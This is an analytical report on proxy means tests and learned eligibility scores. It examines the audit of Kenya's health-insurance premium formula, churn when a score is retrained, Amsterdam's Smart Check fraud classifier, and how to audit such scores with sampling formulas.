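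The scheme also uses a proxy means test for its usual purpose, deciding who gets aid. The test identifies households that the government considers too poor to contribute, and the government pays their premiums, according to KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024). A household that the test misses gets a bill instead of free cover.

The formula the Authority disclosed is an ordinary least-squares regression, the technique Grosh and Baker used in 1995, though press reports call the tool an AI system.

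Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) breaks down the score for an illustrative farming family of four in Murang'a County. Owning a home raised the family's predicted monthly income by 3,287 shillings, a phone by 2,970 and electricity by 2,139, while an iron roof lowered it by 1,710. Surprisingly, a concrete floor lowered the prediction by 2,338 shillings and mud walls raised it by 126, which can happen in a regression when traits tend to occur together.

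The family's actual income was 11,000 shillings a month, and its predicted income was 18,500. At 2.75% of income, the family should pay 303 shillings, but its bill would be 509, slightly more than the old flat fee.

### Rebuilding the formula

In March 2024 the government published the formula's mathematical form, but not the traits or their weights. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the Authority for both under Kenya's access to information law. The Authority did not acknowledge the request until the journalists complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to respond. In November the Authority sent a ten-page document that named the survey and the traits and gave the regression formula, but left out the weights.

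The auditors could estimate the weights themselves because they could get the data the Authority had used to fit its formula, the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, which covers about 17,000 households. Most of the survey was in the statistics bureau's public catalogue, and the bureau supplied the missing variables on request. The auditors matched the formula's 43 variables to the survey's questions and calculated a few, such as the share of working-age men and women in a household, from other answers.

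The auditors then followed the disclosed method, using one regression for urban households and another for rural ones. Each predicts the logarithm of consumption per person. They fitted both on 80% of the households and tested them on the other 20%.

Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The reconstruction's R² values were also close to those in a working paper on the same survey, co-written by a researcher who had helped develop the Authority's system. The rebuilt formula is therefore probably similar to the one the Authority disclosed, though two formulas can have the same R² and still produce different results for individual households.

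### Overcharged poor, undercharged rich

The formula explained 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46% among rural ones, which is normal for a proxy means test. It overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and was correct for 16%. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60% of the wealthiest households. The text of the methodology doesn't include the margin within which a prediction counted as correct.

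Least squares pulls predictions towards the average, so charging 2.75% of predicted income tends to take a larger share of actual income from poorer households than from richer ones. The next table estimates the share of its income that a typical household would pay at different living standards. It assumes that income equals consumption and that the logarithm of income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, and it ignores the 300-shilling minimum. The last column shows a flat fee set so that a household in the middle pays 2.75%.

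| Household's position in its area | Rural formula | Urban formula | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer than 98% of households | 5.3% | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Poorer than 90% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| In the middle | 2.75% | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| Richer than 90% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Richer than 98% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

A formula with an R² of zero would charge every household the same flat fee, and one with an R² of 1 would charge everyone 2.75%. Kenya's rural formula is about halfway from the flat fee to the 2.75% rate, and the urban one is about two thirds of the way. The auditors are right that the poorest pay too large a share, but a compulsory flat fee would take an even larger share from them. The old fee, however, was voluntary for informal workers, so a family that couldn't afford it could stay out and pay nothing.

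The auditors also measured exclusion errors, counting a household as excluded if it was below the official poverty line but the formula placed it above. The line was 3,947 shillings a month in rural areas and 7,193 in urban ones, presumably per person, since the formula predicts consumption per person. Among the poorest 40% of households, roughly the share below the line, the exclusion error was 39%. The formula placed more than half of the poorest quarter outside that quarter. The 39% is close to the average that Brown and colleagues found in nine African countries, so the Kenyan formula is not unusually inaccurate.

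Exclusion error is a poor measure of overcharging because the premium rises gradually instead of jumping at the poverty line. Suppose a rural household lives on 3,900 shillings per person and the formula predicts 4,000. This counts as an exclusion error, although the household's bill is less than 3% too high. If another household lives on 2,000 and the formula predicts 3,900, its bill is almost double what it should be, but this doesn't count as an exclusion error. Auditors of a premium should report how much each income group overpays.

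Two households from the survey show how large the errors can be. In Murang'a County, an elderly farmer and his wife drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals for lack of food. The formula overestimated their income partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had completed a year of vocational school. Lighthouse Reports calculates that the formula would charge them more than 2.5 times too much. In Meru County, a young farmhand who lives alone in a rented home has electricity and finished secondary school. The formula put her income at nearly twice its actual level.

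The minimum premium makes such ratios hard to translate into bills. If a couple lived on 6,000 shillings a month and the formula predicted 15,000, their premium would be 413 shillings, compared with 165 if it were based on the correct figure. But the Authority charges at least 300, so a correct prediction would lower their premium by only 113 shillings. The other 135 shillings of the overcharge come from the minimum.

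A similar problem affects the evidence from Embakasi, a crowded part of Nairobi, where a volunteer told the reporters that most of the people she registers have to pay 650 shillings a month. The investigation says this can be 10% or more of income for people below the poverty line. That is roughly true of someone who lives alone at the urban line, for whom it is 9%, but for a family of four at the line it is 2.3%, less than the official rate. Many of the people she registers may be far below the line, but the size of the premium alone doesn't show that the formula overcharged them.

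The timing of the payments can harm people as much as the amount. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi, put off registering until she broke her leg and needed an operation. Her premium was 650 shillings a month, but the hospital told her to pay for a whole year, or 7,800 shillings. Friends raised less than half. She eventually had the operation but has been unable to afford later payments or aftercare.

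### Poor households in better-off groups

The auditors also compared exclusion errors between groups. They found that the formula missed a larger share of the poor in groups that are better off on average, as in the example of towns and villages. It was more likely to wrongly place a poor household above the line if the household had electricity, if its head had finished secondary school, or if it was in a richer county.

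The results by sex follow this pattern too. Households made up mostly of women were less often poor than those made up mostly of men, but when they were poor, the formula was more likely to classify them as non-poor.

Comparisons between counties are probably the least certain. A fifth of the survey is about 3,400 households, of which perhaps 1,400 are poor. That is about 30 poor households in each of Kenya's 47 counties, so a county's exclusion error would have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. Comparing broad groups of counties would be more reliable.

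The auditors then ran a regression to see which traits predicted exclusion among households with the same consumption. The results partly restate the formula, because when two households consume the same amount, only their traits can give them different scores. A trait that raises predicted income will therefore usually raise the chance of exclusion too. The regression can help explain errors to the public, but it isn't independent evidence of bias.

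### IDinsight's warning and its proposed repair

The Authority knew about some of these problems before it launched the scheme on 1 October 2024. It had hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to review the formula. In a report finished in late September, which the auditors obtained, IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households".

Much of the criticism concerned the survey. IDinsight wrote that it included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and that several economic shocks had made it out of date. IDinsight expected the formula to keep miscalculating contributions without new data, especially for poor households. No new national survey was available, so it recommended changes to limit the harm and a way for people to contest their premiums.

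IDinsight mainly proposed replacing the single prediction with two steps. Logistic regressions would first estimate each household's chance of being low, middle or high income and sort it into one of those categories. A separate model for each category would then place the household in a narrower income band. IDinsight also proposed leaving some possessions and demographic traits out of the first step.

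Fixed rules would then override some predictions. For example, if the head of the household was retired, a housewife or not working, the household would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings a month. Since 2.75% of 10,000 is 275 shillings, everyone in this band would pay the minimum of 300. The rule would protect poor pensioners, but it would also give wealthy ones the lowest premium.

IDinsight collected some data of its own and estimated that the changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. It did not guarantee an overall improvement and said it could not give accuracy figures without up-to-date national data.

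The auditors rebuilt this version too and tested it on households from the 2021 survey. It placed 47% of low-income households in the correct income band, compared with 54% for the original formula. Some households that should have paid the minimum of 300 shillings would have paid 800 or more. (The 54% doesn't contradict the finding that the formula overestimated 80% of the poorest. A household can be in the right band even if its exact prediction is too high, and the low-income group appears to be larger.)

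This result is a reason to doubt the repair, but the test put IDinsight's version at a disadvantage to the original. The consultants had used newer data to correct for changes since the survey, and a test on 2021 households can't show whether this worked for households that registered in 2024. The test favors the formula that fits the old survey best, which is what least squares is designed to produce.

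It is also unclear which version Kenyans have been paying under. IDinsight delivered the code for its version to the Ministry of Health by the end of September 2024 and left implementation to the Authority and Safaricom, the telecoms company that leads the consortium behind the digital system. But in November 2025 the Authority said the original formula was in use. It did not answer the reporters' questions about the discrepancy.

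### Was the overcharging deliberate?

Any least-squares formula fitted to a survey tends to overestimate the means of poor households, so the error rates alone can't support the newsrooms' claim that the system was designed from the start to overcharge the poorest. Lighthouse Reports makes the same point in its methodology.

David Khaoya, a health economist who helped develop the system for a consultancy advising the ministry, told the reporters that the designers knew they could not classify both rich and poor households correctly. He said the government chose to prioritize identifying the rich because a rich person who gets a low bill will never report it, while a poor person who gets a high one can appeal.

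This argument is right about the rich, but it depends on poor people being able to appeal successfully. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while she was pregnant, appealed through the automated line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

An engineer who worked on the model said the government had asked whether it could produce "a higher yield". The investigation doesn't establish whether anyone changed the formula as a result. Another source said the International Labour Organization and the World Bank had both warned that the method would work poorly for irregular informal earnings. Both sources are anonymous, so the IDinsight report is stronger evidence that officials had received a warning before they went ahead.

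### The Authority's reply

The Authority did not answer the auditors' questions before publication, but it defended the tool in a statement on 6 May 2026. According to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026), it called proxy means testing a global best practice and said that the old scheme had treated the poor worse. Under that scheme, someone who earned 10,000 shillings a month paid a flat 500, or 5%, while someone who earned a million paid 1,700, or 0.17%.

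The table above supports that comparison, but the comparison assumes that the formula makes no mistakes and charges every household exactly 2.75% of its income. The 300-shilling minimum also takes 5% from a household with an income of 6,000 shillings.

The Authority also said that 92% of the informal households it had assessed were paying 850 shillings a month or less. People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) breaks this down into 45% who pay 300 to 500 shillings and 47% who pay 501 to 850. These figures describe the formula's predictions, not its accuracy. A premium of 501 to 850 shillings implies an income of about 18,200 to 30,900 a month. Such a premium could be correct for an urban family of four near the poverty line, which would owe up to 791 shillings, but it is too much for a rural family of four at the line, which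 would owe 434. To answer the audit, the Authority would have to measure the actual incomes of a sample of these households.

According to the same article, Africa Uncensored claimed that the formula would overcharge 80% to 90% of people. The published methodology gives the 80% figure only for the poorest households, and many others pay too little.

The Authority also said that its process "continually evolves as household information improves", and that some of the questions the journalists had highlighted were for future models and did not affect current premiums. If so, the live formula may differ from the one it disclosed in November 2025, which could limit how far the reconstruction applies. The statement, as reported, included no weights, error rates or dates of changes. A day later, Africa Uncensored replied that its concerns about fairness remained unresolved, according to People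 Daily's *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA after expose* (2026).

### What the reconstruction can't show

The auditors acknowledge that the Authority may have cleaned the data, filled in missing answers or adjusted the predictions in ways it did not disclose. Adjusting the predictions could raise bills considerably. A formula that predicts the logarithm of consumption gives a typical figure for similar households, which is lower than their average because a few of them are much richer. Under the table's assumptions, if the Authority scaled up the rural predictions to match total consumption, every rural bill would rise by about 10%.

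The audit also relies on survey answers, which had no effect on anyone's premium. People who register with the Authority, however, could lower their bills by hiding a fridge or a motorbike. The Authority says it takes some values from government databases rather than from applicants, but these records can also be wrong. Overcharging in practice could therefore be more or less common than in the survey.

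Using the 2021 survey for both fitting and testing also hides any errors caused by the model ageing. At the rate Aiken and colleagues found, ageing would add about two percentage points to the errors over five years. But prices have also risen since 2021, so unless the Authority adjusts for inflation, its predictions are too low in today's shillings and every household pays a smaller share of its current income.

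Lighthouse Reports did not compare the formula with alternatives such as charging by area or paying for health care entirely from taxes. The audit can show that the formula misjudges many poor households, but not that another method would treat them better at the same cost.

### Court rulings

Kenyan courts have considered the insurance scheme several times, but the main rulings have not assessed the formula's accuracy. In July 2024 the High Court declared the law behind the scheme unconstitutional, mainly because the public had too little chance to comment on it (*Aura v Cabinet Secretary, Ministry of Health & 11 others*, 2024). The Court of Appeal suspended that decision in September while it considered the government's appeal, and the launch went ahead.

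Petitioners later challenged the means test directly, but from the opposite side to the audit. They argued that it discriminated against employees, who pay 2.75% of their gross salary, while other households pay on an estimate based on what they own. In *Mweresa & 3 others v Social Health Authority & another* (2025), the High Court struck out the case because related cases were still pending. The judge called the contribution "problematic" because employees already pay income tax on the same gross salary, but left that issue to the other cases.

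The ruling most relevant to the formula came in March 2026, two months before the audit. Justice Bahati Mwamuye found that the government had launched the scheme before its systems were ready and had violated the rights to health and dignity (Gitonga, 2026, *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*). The judge kept the scheme running because more than 18.7 million people had already enrolled, but gave the government 90 days to submit a plan to the court that included fair and effective means testing for informal workers.

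The court upheld the scheme's legal framework but ordered an accessible complaints system and quarterly progress reports for a year, according to Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports* (2026). The order doesn't appear to define "fair" by any error rate or limit on overcharging, so the government could argue that the existing formula already complies. The 90 days ended in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the government has changed the formula in response. Capital FM's *High Court Transfers SHA Constitutional Petition to Milimani Division* (2026) reports that the High Court moved another constitutional petition about the Authority that month to a division already hearing similar cases.

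Enrolment has continued to grow. President William Ruto told parliament in November 2026 that 33.7 million people were registered, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). When the audit came out in May, more than 20 million had registered, but only about 5 million were paying regularly. Unaffordable premiums are one possible reason, but reports of fraud and hospitals' complaints about unpaid claims may also have put people off.

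## What changes when a score is retrained?

An audit like Kenya's covers one version of a score, so its findings go out of date faster when the operator releases new versions more often. Ministries typically update proxy means tests only every five to eight years, but the operator of a learned classifier could retrain it every month.

Some findings carry over from one version to the next. If two versions use the same traits, neither can detect that a family's main earner has just lost a job. But the error rates, and which groups bear most of the errors, depend on the weights, so an auditor has to measure them again for each version.

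A learned rule may also be too complex to publish as a list of weights. Kenya's formula has 43 variables, while the phone model in Bangladesh used 1,578 measures. In a model built with gradient boosting, owning a fridge has no fixed weight, because its effect on the score can depend on the household's other answers. An operator can still publish the model as a computer file so that outsiders can run invented households through it. But a family can't check its own score by hand, and an auditor can compare two versions only by running both on the same households.

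### Same error rates, different households

Decision churn is the share of households whose eligibility changes only because a new version has replaced the old one. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines the general form of this measure:

churn = cases that the two versions decide differently ÷ all cases

To measure churn in an eligibility score, an analyst applies the old and new versions to the same registry answers. If the ministry has also updated the answers, some families will gain or lose aid because they have had a baby or replaced their roof, and those changes don't count as churn.

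Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 households are poor. The old and new versions each select 2,000 households, and 1,700 of these are the same.

| | Poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by both versions | 1,120 | 580 | 1,700 |
| Dropped by the new version | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Added by the new version | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Selected by neither | 1,520 | 6,180 | 7,700 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

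Each version selects 1,300 poor households, so both have an exclusion error of 57% and an inclusion error of 35%. Yet 600 households change status, a churn of 6%. Among the recipients, 15% lose their aid, and most of those are poor. The new version corrects 300 mistakes by adding 180 poor households and dropping 120 that aren't poor. It also makes 300 new mistakes, so the error rates stay the same.

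Error rates put almost no limit on churn. With the rates in this example, the two versions could select the same households or entirely different ones. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* gives a similar example, in which a model that is right in 90% of cases is replaced by one that is right in 91%. The replacement could change anywhere from 1% to 19% of decisions.

Two versions of a score can also be highly correlated and still select many different recipients. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.96 between them produces the 15% turnover in the example. About 8% of recipients would still change at a correlation of 0.99, and about 25% at 0.90. Turnover is this high because many households have scores close to the cutoff, where a small change in the weights can alter the decision.

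The new version's mistakes may also affect different people. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 poor households are older people living alone, and the old version selects 215 of them, an exclusion error of 57%. If these households make up 100 of the 180 poor households that the new version drops but only 20 of the 180 that it adds, their exclusion error rises to 73%. For the other poor households it falls from 57% to 53%. The overall rate stays the same, so an auditor who checked only that rate would miss the shift.

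Adam and Haibe-Kains (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, note that updates can raise a model's overall accuracy while introducing errors, known as predictive churn, in cases that the old version got right. They propose combining the old version's predictions with the new one's, which reduced churn more than existing methods did on images, text and tables of data. Combining versions of an eligibility score would give families steadier payments, but it could also preserve some of the old version's mistakes.

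A ministry can estimate which decisions are likely to change when it retrains a score. It draws a random sample of households from its own survey, allowing repeats, fits a second model to that sample and checks where the two models disagree. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested this on eight chemistry datasets. In all eight, disagreement between two models predicted which results would change after retraining better than a single model's uncertainty did. Household surveys may behave differently from chemistry data, but the check requires fitting only one extra model.

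### Where the labels come from

A proxy means test gets its labels from a reference survey, which covers households whether or not they receive aid. Learned scores can use surveys too, as the phone models in Togo and Bangladesh did. But surveys are expensive, so an agency that wants to retrain often may instead use its own records of past awards or investigations.

These records contain outcomes only for people someone has already selected. Suppose a ministry visits its recipients each year, measures their consumption and retrains its score on the results. The visits show which recipients aren't poor, so the new version may have a lower inclusion error. But the ministry learns nothing about the households it turned away. If the first version wrongly rejected most poor tenants, few tenants will appear in the new training data, and the next version may reject them too.

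Training on past awards is riskier still, because the label is then the official's decision rather than the family's living standard. If officials wrongly rejected a poor family, the rejection enters the training data as the right answer.

Retraining a score on records of past investigations can preserve a false pattern indefinitely. Suppose two districts have 1,000 recipients each, and 100 people in each district have a serious error in their files. Caseworkers investigate 300 randomly chosen people in the first district and 100 in the second, and find 30 errors in the first and 10 in the second. If an analyst assumes that everyone else's file is correct, the first district seems to have three times as many errors. A model that divides next year's 400 investigations in the same proportion will send 300 to the first district again. Investigators will again find 30 errors there and 10 in the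 second, which will seem to confirm the model.

The analyst could avoid this mistake by using only the people whom caseworkers had investigated, since the error rate among them was 10% in both districts. But that works only because the caseworkers chose people at random. If they had picked people who looked suspicious, the error rates would partly reflect their suspicions.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a real case of this kind, in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to Amnesty, the original design was already discriminatory, and a self-learning mechanism then reproduced the bias, so the system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, and the government resigned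 over the scandal in 2021.

Once a programme is running, even a new reference survey can be misleading, because the transfers raise recipients' consumption. If a transfer adds 20% to a household's consumption, the logarithm rises by 0.18. A household that would be at 7.6 without the transfer is then recorded at 7.78, above the invented formula's cutoff of 7.7. A formula fitted to such data may score similar households as no longer needing help. The analyst can reduce the problem by subtracting the transfer from consumption before fitting the weights, but this doesn't correct for a fridge or roof repair that families may have bought with earlier payments.

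### Choosing a version with old data

An agency that retrains its score usually has several candidate versions and has to choose one before it knows how well each will work. A World Bank competition tested this choice. It ran from November 2025 to February 2026, with 1,322 registered participants and more than 500 valid entries (World Bank, *Poverty Prediction Challenge*, 2026).

Participants trained models on three household surveys that recorded consumption. They then used the models to predict consumption and poverty rates in three newer surveys, from which the organisers had removed the consumption data. They could submit several models and see how well each did on the part of the newer data from 2015 to 2018. Each participant then had to pick one model for the final ranking, which used data from 2022, after the pandemic.

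The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* reports that nearly half of the participants failed to pick their best model. Of those whose best model would have put them in the top ten, only one finished there. Models that did well on the earlier data often did well overall, but small leads frequently disappeared or reversed in 2022. A ministry could therefore use an old survey to rule out weak models, but it shouldn't read much into a difference of one or two percentage points between the best models.

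Picking the best model is partly luck. Someone who submits ten almost equally good models has only about a one in ten chance of choosing the one that will come first, though choosing another may do little harm. It is more worrying that models relying on ordinary household traits often predicted that poverty had fallen when it had risen, as similar models did in Uganda.

This result matters most for programmes with a poverty-line rule, since overstating everyone's consumption by the same percentage doesn't change whom a quota selects. The competition scored household predictions and poverty rates together, so its rankings don't show which model would have been best at choosing households for a fixed number of places.

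### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a learned classifier called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. It did not decide who was eligible. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated the application if necessary, and a third made the decision. Being flagged could still be distressing. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes, and an investigation could delay much-needed payments. Unlike in an aid programme, the people harmed were those whom the system wrongly selected.

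Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 traits, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its training labels had two weaknesses, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. City staff had used their own judgement to decide which cases deserved investigation. They had also labelled more than half of the training cases as deserving it, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

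The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
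| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 26% | 44% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests the opposite. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people.

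The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among cases that didn't deserve investigation. The reweighted version wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to face a needless investigation, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city hadn't checked for this, and Lighthouse Reports found it later.

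In mid-2023 the city ran the reweighted version on nearly 1,600 new applications. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

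The excess investigations probably occurred because the city had set the threshold for flagging too low for a model trained mostly on suspicious cases, which tends to overestimate how common such cases are. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

The reversal is harder to explain. The applicants had changed, and the results now had real consequences for them, so reweighting may not have been the only cause. Chance could also have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap could easily be due to chance. If both error rates were twice as high, chance would be a less likely explanation. The version that seemed balanced on one year's applications was not balanced on the next group's, even though nobody had changed the model.

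Outsiders could trace these changes because the city cooperated. It gave the journalists several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The city couldn't recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases. Its new results for the reweighted version also differed somewhat from those in its bias report, though they led to the same conclusions.

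A council of benefit recipients and their advocates called for the project to end in March 2022, arguing that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023, although some staff wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to the screening method the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people.

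### Does retraining discourage gaming?

Retraining could make a score harder to game by changing the weights before people learn them. If Colombia had often changed its formula in secret, officials would have found it harder to place families just below the cutoff of 47. But the experiment in Indonesia showed that people don't need to know the weights to guess that a television counts against them.

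Retraining can also take aid away from honest families when others game the score. Suppose 600 households have no television and consume 2,000 currency units per person on average, while 400 have one and consume 4,000. If 200 of the owners hide their televisions, 800 households will be recorded as having none, and their average consumption will be 2,500. A formula refitted to these answers would predict 2,500 for a family that had never owned a television. That is above the invented formula's cutoff of about 2,210, so the family would lose its aid.

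Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, studied what happens when an operator keeps retraining a score that people are gaming. In their model, a person gains by changing a behaviour that raises the score, but each further change costs more effort than the last. For a single behaviour, the best response is

change in behaviour = weight on the behaviour ÷ cost of changing it

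If each text message adds 2 shillings to a payment and the cost parameter is 0.5, a person sends four extra texts. Ordinary regression does not account for this response. Björkegren and colleagues propose choosing weights that will predict well after people have reacted to them, which usually means relying less on behaviours that are easy to fake.

A simulation compares the two approaches using three behaviours, one of which predicts the right payment very well but is easy to fake. The operator retrains the rule on data from all earlier rounds. The table shows the average squared error of the payments.

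| Rule | Error if nobody reacts | Error after people react |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.3 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | 9.2 | 1.9 |

Paying everyone the same amount would give an error of about 10. The first two rules did far worse than that, and only the third began to improve on it. A ministry that retrained once a year would therefore spend two years making much worse decisions than if it had used no score.

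Retraining on only the latest data made things worse, because the rule kept switching between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easy to fake. When the weight was high, people faked the behaviour, so the next version gave it little weight. People then stopped faking it, and it became a good predictor again. In a similar simulation in a 2025 revision of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, each retrained rule had an error below 2 on its training data but above 1,000 in use. An auditor who tested each version on held-out cases from the same data would have approved them all.

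Björkegren and colleagues chose these numbers to show how standard methods can fail, so the sizes of the errors are a poor guide to those in any real programme. Retraining can stabilise more quickly under other conditions. Gaming can even improve predictions if the people who can most easily change their behaviour are the ones the programme wants to select.

They also ran a field experiment in Kenya, in which 1,557 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. Some participants saw the exact formula, and others knew only what it was meant to predict. Showing people the formula reduced the performance of ordinary rules by an average of 23%. For rules designed to account for gaming, the loss was about 8% in the 2020 version of the study and 9.3% in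 the 2025 revision.

The experiment is good evidence that an operator can publish a score and still limit gaming. It is weaker evidence about retraining, which Björkegren and colleagues examined only in simulations. Phone use is also easier to change than a roof or a household's size, so the losses might be smaller for a typical proxy means test than for a score based on phone records.

To build a rule that anticipates gaming, a ministry would need to know how hard each trait is to fake. Björkegren and colleagues measured this by paying people to change their behaviour. In a 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, they tried a cheaper method, asking people how they would respond if offered such payments. Their model suggests that these answers would give about four fifths of the improvement from the experimental measurements for a published rule that predicted income, but the answers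 gave no improvement for a rule that predicted intelligence.

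## How should an eligibility score be audited?

An audit should start with a written statement of whom the programme is for, because without one nobody can count the people the programme misses. Jordan's main cash transfer, Takaful, for example, ranks applicants with a formula modelled on a proxy means test and pays the poorest until the places run out. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the formula counts only the Jordanian citizens in a household. Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to their children, so a woman with a Syrian husband and three children counts as living alone. The formula treats a large family as a sign of need, so she is less likely to qualify, and if she does, she gets the minimum of 40 dinars (about $56) a month. An auditor who used the agency's definition of a household would not count her treatment as an error.

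The statement should cover how the auditor will measure living standards and adjust for family size, which residents count, and how many places the programme has. Officials may find this hard because, as Narayanan (2025) points out in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, they rarely agree on goals in the abstract. They usually compare specific policies and pick one they can accept, whereas a learned score needs an explicit goal. If officials don't set it, the people who build the model may choose whatever is easiest to program. Narayanan suggests that goals may have to be set while the model is being built and tested. An auditor could help by showing officials who would gain and lose under two or three definitions of poverty, before anyone calculates the final error rates.

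### Drawing the sample

The auditor then needs a reference survey whose sample is not drawn from the registry. A sample of registered households can show how well the score ranks them, but it leaves out families that interviewers never visited. It is safer to pick small areas at random, list everyone who lives there (including lodgers, live-in staff and people in makeshift shelters), and draw households from that list.

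Interviewers measure each household's consumption, fill in the programme's own form, and ask whether the household applied, qualified and received money. The auditor can then calculate the score the household should have and compare it with the one in the registry. The interviewers shouldn't work for the agency that pays the benefit, and they should tell households that their answers won't affect the benefit. The auditor should also subtract any transfer from a recipient's consumption, as an analyst would before refitting a score.

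### How many households?

The precision of the exclusion error depends on how many poor households are in the sample:

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the exclusion error and n is the number of poor households in the sample. If p is 40% and the sample includes 150 poor households from a group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 150), or about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be 33% or 47%. With 600 poor households, the margin is about 4 points.

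This assumes that the auditor picks households one at a time from the whole group. To save on travel, interviewers usually visit several households in each village, and neighbours tend to be alike, so each extra household in a village adds less information. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of poor households per village in the sample, and r measures how similar neighbours' results are, from 0 to 1. With ten poor households per village and an r of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the margin of error is multiplied by √1.9, an increase of about 38%.

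| Poor households in the group's sample | Margin without clustering | Margin with clustering | Interviews needed if 30% are poor | Interviews needed if 15% are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 points | 11 points | 500 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 6 points | 8 points | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 600 | 4 points | 5 points | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Measuring a household's consumption takes hours, so few countries could afford to survey 600 poor households in every district. An auditor can reduce the cost by sampling poor areas more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it. Estimating inclusion error requires enough recipients in the sample, rather than enough poor households. A random sample of 2,000 households would include only about 100 recipients of a programme that covers 5% of the population, so the auditor should draw extra recipients from the payment list.

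The auditor should report errors at least by region, family size, age and the sex of the household head. Gaps between groups are harder to measure than the rates themselves. With 150 poor households in each of two groups, the margin for the difference is about 11 points even without clustering. That is precise enough to confirm a gap like the one between 60% and 22% in the towns and villages example, but not a gap of five points. An auditor who tests 20 groups should expect about one to stand out by chance. Naming the main groups in advance reduces this risk, but the auditor should still look at others, since Amsterdam's mistake was not checking full-time parents. The auditor should confirm any surprising gap with new data.

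### Errors at the real cutoff

The auditor should count both errors using the programme's actual cutoff and number of places, and report coverage and the poverty rate alongside them. These figures matter in Jordan, for example, where the International Labour Organization, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that social assistance reached fewer than 10% of households and less than a third of the officially poor.

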